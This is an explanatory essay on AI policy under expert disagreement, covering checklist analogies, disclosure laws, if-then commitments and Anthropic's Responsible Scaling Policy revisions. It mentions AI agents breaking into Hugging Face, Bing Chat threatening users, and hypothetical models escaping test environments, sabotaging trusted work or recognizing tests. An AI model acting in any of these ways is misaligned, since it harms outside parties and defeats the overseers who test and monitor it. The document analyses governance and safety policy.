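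A nurse who needs to clean their hands 20 times in an hour, for 30 seconds each time, will spend ten minutes of that hour doing it. Skipping one cleaning will probably hurt nobody, and if a patient does fall ill days later, no one can trace the infection to it. The nurse does the work, and the patient gets most of the benefit. In a Nigerian study, staff cleaned their hands 31% of the time overall but 63% of the time after a risk of contact with body fluids, when they were in danger themselves, though their opinion of hand hygiene presumably stayed the same.

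Making the task easier can help more than further persuasion. In the 1990s the University of Geneva's hospitals put alcohol rub at the bedside, where staff could use it in seconds without a sink, and ran a poster campaign with support from senior managers. Hand-hygiene compliance rose from 48% in 1994 to 66% in 1997, though staff still missed a third of the occasions. They washed with soap and water about as often as before, so nearly all the improvement came from the rub. The campaign may have changed some minds, but if that had been the main cause, washing should have increased too.

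### A checklist that everyone reported using

A surgical safety checklist is a short list of steps that the team confirms aloud before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they check that they have the right patient and have given antibiotics in time. The WHO's version has 19 items and costs almost nothing to print.

In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported results from hospitals in eight rich and poor countries, one in each, that had introduced a surgical safety checklist. Many health systems then adopted the checklist. Ontario made its hospitals publish how often they used it, and they reported using it in nearly every operation. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues compared three months before the checklist with three months after it at 101 Ontario hospitals.

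| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations studied | About 7,700 | About 216,000 |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Relative fall in deaths | 47% | 8.5%, not statistically significant |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, so the checklist may still have saved lives. If the central estimate is right, about 64 fewer patients died in three months, which would be a large benefit from such a simple measure. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, since their death rate before the checklist was already lower than the rate the other eight hospitals achieved with it.

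The earlier study probably exaggerated the effect. It had no control group, and deaths fell from about 56 to 32, few enough that chance could have made the effect look much bigger or smaller than it was. The eight hospitals had also chosen to take part, and their teams knew researchers were watching.

Another explanation is that many teams in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Levy and colleagues documented this practice in 2012 at an American children's hospital whose records showed full use of its checklist. In the 142 operations they watched, teams carried out an average of 4 of the 13 steps before the first cut. Such records don't distinguish a team that discovers a missing antibiotic from one that recites the list without paying attention. A government that requires them can therefore get near-perfect compliance on paper without much change in the operating room.

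Results elsewhere suggest that the way hospitals introduce a checklist matters. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety*, a review of 25 studies, reports mixed results. Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety program, and *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that deaths among surgical patients there fell by 36.6%, with no similar improvement among other patients. The rest of the program may have contributed to the fall.

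Berry, Edmondson and colleagues (2017), in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe a twelve-part program in South Carolina to change how surgical teams work together. In the 14 hospitals that completed it, the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% between 2010 and 2013, while it rose slightly in the state's other hospitals. Participation was voluntary, so the 14 hospitals may have been better managed to begin with.

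### Which of these conditions AI has

AI resembles the first two cases in some ways. Only a few companies can build frontier models, as only a few made most of the world's CFCs, so an agreement would need few signatures. Some of the field's leading scientists now support pacing too. When Grace compared Asilomar with AI in 2015, AI researchers rarely led efforts to reduce the risk, whereas leading molecular biologists had initiated the 1974 pause. By 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had signed a statement asking for the tools needed to slow AI development.

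AI mostly lacks an authority that can penalize people who refuse safeguards because they doubt the danger. The NIH could withhold grants, and members of the Montreal Protocol could close their markets. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, so no public funder has comparable power over them. The US government has some power, as it showed when it delayed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has used that power case by case and can't apply it in the same way to a developer in China. Export controls on AI chips are the nearest equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade provisions, but so far the United States has used them to hold China back and has not offered to lift them for countries that accept common safety rules.

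AI companies also have no good substitute for the dangerous product. DuPont could give up CFCs and sell refrigerator makers other refrigerants. An AI company that holds back a more capable model can keep selling its current one, but customers may leave as soon as a rival offers something better.

New evidence may not settle as much for AI as it did for recombinant DNA. The 1977 finding about K-12 applied to most experiments in the field, and it continued to apply because scientists kept using the same strain. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a finding that one model is safe may be weak evidence about the next. Starting with strict rules and relaxing them in stages would be harder if each new model had to be assessed afresh.

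Some AI rules provide for revision. SB 53, for example, requires a yearly review of its definitions. Companies also revise their own safety frameworks often, but they don't have to publish a proposal for comment or win a vote in an open meeting first. The NIH loosened its rules after experts agreed that the K-12 strain of E. coli was harmless, whereas AI companies weakened their promises to pause while their leaders' warnings were getting sharper.

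AI companies' problems look more like those in hospitals. Like a nurse with a full ward, an AI company spends time or money on precautions that mostly protect other people, and if it skips one, nobody may be able to trace a later harm to the omission. Companies have also kept only about half of their White House pledges, as far as public evidence shows. The audits they promised in 2026 could turn out like Ontario's checklists. A company can hire an auditor by the deadline and then give that auditor too little time or access to find anything. Every company could adopt audits this way, and a count of signed contracts would not distinguish them from companies whose auditors had delayed a release.

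## What can be adopted while the disagreement lasts?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say experts are unlikely to reach a consensus about AI risk. They describe two entrenched camps with different worldviews and ways of weighing evidence, so new findings may not bring them together. If that is right, a government that waits for agreement could wait indefinitely. But some measures may not need agreement. Governments and companies can build defenses that would help whichever camp is right, or start with disclosure and leave limits for later. They can also promise safeguards that apply only if a danger appears, and look for measures that people support for different reasons.

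### Building resilience while the evidence comes in

The view of AI as a normal technology rests largely on how slowly new technologies change the world. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish inventing a method, such as the large language model, from turning it into products and from the still slower process of reorganizing work around those products. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity's benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics, because factories first had to change their layout and how they trained workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

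People adopt AI most slowly where its mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors spotting the illness first. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this, and the regulation of medical devices and other high-risk products, to keep slowing AI adoption. They think most of the risk comes from using AI, so slow adoption should give people time to notice problems and respond.

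In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor reject a compromise between the two camps, because a measure that reduces one danger can increase another. Licensing a handful of developers might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power and leave thousands of applications with the same weaknesses. Publishing model weights has the opposite effects. They therefore recommend policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own view of AI is wrong. Their "no regret" list includes research on risks, technical expertise in government, transparency requirements, early warning systems, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers. The general aim is resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They would also cautiously promote competition and open models, although they admit that this could make a superintelligent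 AI harder to control.

Resilience is less reassuring if AI greatly increases the number of attempted attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that existing defenses against bioterrorism, such as restrictions on dangerous materials, will also work against terrorists who use AI. That may be true of each attempt. But suppose the defenses stop 95% of serious attempts and one group tries every decade. An attack would then succeed about once in 200 years. If AI let 20 times as many groups try, an attack would succeed about once in ten years, even though the defenses still stopped 95% of attempts.

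OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is also a problem for this view. The agents that broke into outside companies were still being tested, so the harm came before any customer had adopted them. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against an accident at the developer. Resilience did help, since Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself.

### How much evidence should come before a law?

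In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that laws should rest on evidence but object to demanding too much of it before acting. They list Narayanan and Kapoor among those who want policymakers not to act on speculative estimates of future risk. They argue that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

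Casper and colleagues also note that people with something to lose often ask for more evidence. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 2024 several members of Congress objected in similar terms to California's SB 1047. The doctor's argument was weaker, because the evidence already existed. The US Surgeon General had concluded by 1965 that smoking causes lung cancer, while nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence about AI catastrophes.

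Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with an AI system, and process rules govern how the developer does it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

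They propose 15 such rules, including registration of frontier models, reports on how people use them, outside risk assessments, and public documentation of security and shutdown procedures. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States only one, creating a government AI institute. Companies may not produce these documents on their own, because lawyers commonly advise businesses against putting safety concerns in writing, since an opponent could use the document in court.

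The two sides are surprisingly close on process rules. Narayanan and Kapoor also want "evidence-seeking policies" and say that governments should judge every AI policy partly by how much they would learn from it. The two sides differ more over urgency and over how willing they would be to restrict developers later.

Companies have an objection that is harder to answer. Casper and colleagues say that their rules are a fairly light burden and that leading developers have already promised to do much of what they ask. Yet California removed outside audits from two bills in two years. An audit is a process rule, but apart from its cost, it may produce evidence that leads to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that stricter laws would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers. That is a good answer for the public, but it won't reassure a company that expects the evidence to be unfavorable.

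### Disclosure first, binding tests later

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic spent several years asking for little more than disclosure. In 2023 and 2024, most policymakers saw AI as comparable to the latest consumer app and were hard to convince that it needed special rules. Nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so even with more political will, a detailed law could have forced companies to do useless work while missing the worst risks.

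Amodei says that when Anthropic gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, some that mattered very little could take up 95% of the effort, while major risks were missing from the list. Laws are harder to rewrite than a company's own policy, so Anthropic supported laws that required developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. These included California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. Legislators could then use this information to write more precise rules.

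By June 2026 Amodei thought it was time for precise rules, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a model could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He wanted frontier models regulated much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block or reverse a release, but only because of these dangers and with protections against political favoritism.

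This approach suits a dispute about severity, because a skeptic can accept disclosure without believing that it will reveal anything terrible. Its weakness is that waiting for a danger to become clear means accepting a period without protection. Amodei conceded in the same essay that the early steps governments were taking were at least a year behind the technology, though he also warned against adopting stricter measures before the evidence supported them. Three months later he was asking for limits on the pace of AI development, and by early December Congress had not passed even the testing rules.

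It is also doubtful how much the disclosure laws contributed to the change of mind. The example Amodei calls most emblematic came from Anthropic's own work on Mythos, which the company chose to publicize. A company less interested in warning people might have kept such a discovery quiet, so the laws could still matter, but their effect is hard to separate from Anthropic's voluntary openness.

Binding tests raise a further problem, since somebody has to decide what to do when the results are unclear. A government can test whether a model can break into a computer by watching it try, but it can't let a model help someone release a pathogen to see whether the help was good enough. Anthropic ran into this problem while trying to keep its own promises.

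### Agreeing on what to do if the danger comes

Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, he argues that people can support such commitments if they agree that certain AI abilities would call for certain safeguards, even if they disagree about whether AI will soon become dangerous. People who expect the abilities soon can support a commitment because it will bring the safeguards, while those who think the abilities are decades away, or will never appear, can support it because it will probably require little beyond testing.

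Suppose a commitment requires $2 million of testing, plus another $100 million of safeguards if the tests show they are needed. A person who sees a 60% chance of that expects the commitment to cost $62 million and thinks the protection is worth it. A person who sees a 1% chance expects it to cost $3 million. Both can support the commitment without agreeing on how likely the safeguards are to be needed.

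Karnofsky's main example is a model that can stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. If a model could walk a novice through making one, the developer would have to release it only in a form that reliably kept determined people from getting such advice. It would also have to store the model's weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model, or even keep it, until it could. Karnofsky's definition of an if-then commitment includes this willingness to delay.

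The hard part is finding out whether a model has crossed the threshold. Ideally, researchers would give novices a model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with novices who had no model. Since nobody can do that, researchers use substitutes:

- They can have volunteers do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive.
- They can have a human expert play the part of the AI, to learn which steps novices need help with.
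- They can ask the model questions about biology and chemistry, which is quick and by far the most common method.

Answering the test questions is easier than making a weapon, so a model that does badly on them probably couldn't guide a novice through making one. A model that does well might still fail to help with the practical work. The tests can therefore show that a weak model is safe, but not that a strong one is dangerous. They become much less useful as models approach the threshold, when the commitment depends on them most.

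### Anthropic's experience

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company published such a framework. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Once a model reached a capability threshold, the policy required the safeguards of the corresponding level. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as AI advanced.

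In May 2025 Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which are meant mainly to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers, additional AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that its commitment pushed it to develop these classifiers and that the cost was reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version, and some companies have since added classifiers for biological weapons. Governments have also drawn on the frameworks in writing their laws.

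This is fairly good evidence that an if-then commitment can get a safeguard adopted before people agree it is needed. Anthropic activated ASL-3 without having shown that its model was dangerous. Its rivals didn't have to share its fears to copy part of its approach, though they may have had other reasons, such as avoiding criticism or preparing for regulation.

However, Anthropic could also change its commitments as it approached them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude 4 Opus without meeting a requirement it set itself in 2023. Anthropic had changed the requirement in an earlier revision, but its version history did not highlight the change. According to its change log, the company also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, the month it activated the safeguards, so that the standard no longer required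 protecting model weights from sophisticated insiders. Excluding them may have been realistic, but it shows how easily a company can change a commitment that only it enforces.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had also hoped that capability thresholds would create agreement. When a model reached one, the company would add its own safeguards and then use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026 it reported that this had mostly not happened. In some cases its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but tests couldn't establish whether they had passed it, a situation Anthropic calls the "zone of ambiguity".

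Biology is its main example. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial finished.

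A company and a government can look at the same ambiguous evidence and reasonably do different things. Suppose that after all the tests, experts see a 40% chance that a model would substantially help a novice. A company that has promised to add safeguards unless the chance is below 5% must add them. A government that restricts companies only when harm is more likely than not will not act, and neither will a rival company that uses the same threshold. An if-then commitment postpones the disagreement about severity, but it returns when people have to decide how much proof the "if" requires.

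Threats other than weapons are no easier to measure. Under the older policy, a model able to do the work of a junior AI researcher would have triggered extra duties. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgments than the company would like. Anthropic decided to write a report on the risk of sabotage by the model whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

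### What Anthropic gave up, and what it kept

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and no longer specified safeguards for two levels above the current one. Anthropic had also planned to protect the weights of more capable models against theft by states, but version 3.0 made this a recommendation for the whole industry.

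Anthropic said it made the change because the evidence was ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company could hardly meet the requirements alone. It cited research by the policy institute RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that they were easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

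The ASL-3 safeguards stayed in place. Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. This version took effect in July and is still the newest listed on Anthropic's policy page, which was last updated on 2 December 2026.

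| If AI systems can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 safeguards | Argue strongly that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the rare specialists needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Apply similar safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-funded groups, probably with protection against theft by states |
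| Sabotage important work that people trust them with | Report on the systems' abilities, the monitoring and the risk | Argue strongly that they won't do so in a way that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | Research stronger security, log and analyze all critical AI development, and publish externally reviewed reports | Argue strongly that neither states, nor company insiders, nor the AI itself will cause a catastrophe |

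The right-hand column sets a result to achieve, while most of the middle column lists work to do. Anthropic could do everything in the last row of its own plan and still be unable to show that its models were safe. It says it expects to meet some of the recommendations anyway, but it can't commit to all of them alone.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund say they reacted rather negatively to the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three realistic choices. It could keep its promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use an escape clause tied to its competitors' conduct, which would reward it for claiming that its own models added little risk. The third choice, which they prefer, was to be more open about the danger and admit that it was unlikely to pause.

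The old policy arguably discouraged honesty. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a pause that could last years, employees have a strong reason to find that it hasn't. A Risk Report doesn't automatically trigger a pause, so the people writing it should find it easier to admit that a model is dangerous.

But the penalty also gave the commitment its value. Williams and Freund point out that releasing a model in breach of a promise would have attracted heavy scrutiny, and that a pause would have been a credible sign of danger. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies the release would not have the same effect. They fear that other companies will use Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without becoming more transparent. Some people have also lost trust in Anthropic, because the escape clause was in a footnote and the company let them believe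 that the promise to pause was firmer than it was. Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defines if-then commitments as including delay when safeguards aren't ready. By that definition, the policy no longer contains a full if-then commitment for the most dangerous models.

The new system has produced some results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says that in October 2026 the company completed one goal almost three months early. It had built an automated method for finding ways around its biological weapons classifiers and compared the method's results with the combined discoveries of outsiders it had paid to do the same work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its argument about misaligned models as a series of claims and lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as models recognizing tests more often than the company believes. Critics can dispute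 specific claims in a document like this, which they couldn't do when told only that a model was below a threshold. Still, Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

Later revisions reduced this problem slightly. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Otherwise, version 3.4 requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

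Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told prospective investors on 10 November that it had met its policy's threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true. But if no existing model counts as "highly capable", it isn't clear that meeting the threshold makes outside review compulsory.

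*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Amodei announced the decision on 30 November. Anthropic had stopped promising to pause, but version 3.1 of its policy stated that it remained free to do so. The pause supports the claim that a company can act cautiously without a rigid commitment. However, a voluntary pause lasts only as long as the company's leaders want it to, and rivals and regulators can't easily plan for another because they can't know in advance what would start it.

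### The same measure for different reasons

People can also support a measure without agreeing on why it is needed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, judges can agree on who should win a case while holding different theories of law, and governments with different philosophies accepted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies the idea to AI and recommends it when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent.

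Stix and Maas discuss researchers who worry mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who worry about much more powerful future systems. Both groups might support rules against AI-generated disinformation, the first to protect public debate today and the second because it thinks a society that can't agree on facts will handle later dangers badly. Stix and Maas argue that legislators pay more attention to a united community. As an example, they cite the scientists who opposed missile defense systems in the 1950s and 1960s, kept to a few concrete goals, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited those systems.

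Incident reporting seems a good candidate for such an agreement. People with quite different views of AI already want it.

| Who | Why they want reports | What they want to learn about |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Existing records come from news stories, which give a distorted picture | How people really use and misuse AI, and how it fails |
| Casper and colleagues | Companies can keep embarrassing failures to themselves | Substantial incidents involving frontier models |
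| Amodei | Society needs to see new dangers as they emerge | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research |

Skeptics who expect few serious incidents have little reason to object to incident reporting, so disagreement about the severity of AI risks is not much of an obstacle to its adoption. California, New York and the European Union have all made it compulsory for frontier developers.

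People who agree that companies should report serious incidents may still disagree about what counts as one. Stix and Maas warn that an agreement may cover only a vague principle, such as that developers should act responsibly, and leave people just as divided over what to do. A hospital tool that misses most cases of sepsis matters a great deal to Narayanan and Kapoor, but it is outside Amodei's four areas. Bing Chat's threats hurt nobody, so a law that required reports only of actual harm would not have covered them. If a model escapes a test environment and the developer catches it before it reaches anyone else, a person who fears loss of control will want to know, but the developer may call it a successful test.

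A broad definition of a reportable incident could satisfy everyone but would produce so many reports that officials might overlook the important ones. Separate duties might be better, with frontier developers reporting escapes and security failures to one body and hospitals reporting faulty tools to their existing regulator. Each side of the disagreement would get the information it cares about most without having to accept the other's priorities.

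Stix and Maas also call these agreements brittle, because the people who make them haven't discussed where they disagree. An incident reporting law could run into this problem as soon as reports arrived. Suppose developers reported ten escapes in a year, all of them contained. Worried researchers would see these as warnings and might ask for a pause, while skeptics would see them as cases in which the safeguards worked. Both groups would have the same facts, but they would need a new agreement on how to respond.

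Another reason Stix and Maas regard such agreements as stopgaps is that people who settle quickly on a measure they all find acceptable may stop looking for a better one. They acknowledge that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent, which some people dispute. The method also doesn't work for measures that one side thinks harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licensing powerful models because they think it would make society less resilient, so letting each side keep its own reasons won't bring them to support it. People who fear a superintelligence may consider licensing and limits on open models among the most important measures.

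Incident reports could nevertheless make if-then commitments easier to apply. A law could require an outside investigation, and a temporary halt to similar tests, whenever a model gained access to computers that its developer had not authorized it to use. It is usually easier to establish that a break-in happened than that a model has a dangerous ability, so the zone of ambiguity would be smaller. However, the stricter safeguards would begin only after something had gone wrong. That might be acceptable for an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but after a pandemic there might be no chance to apply the lesson.
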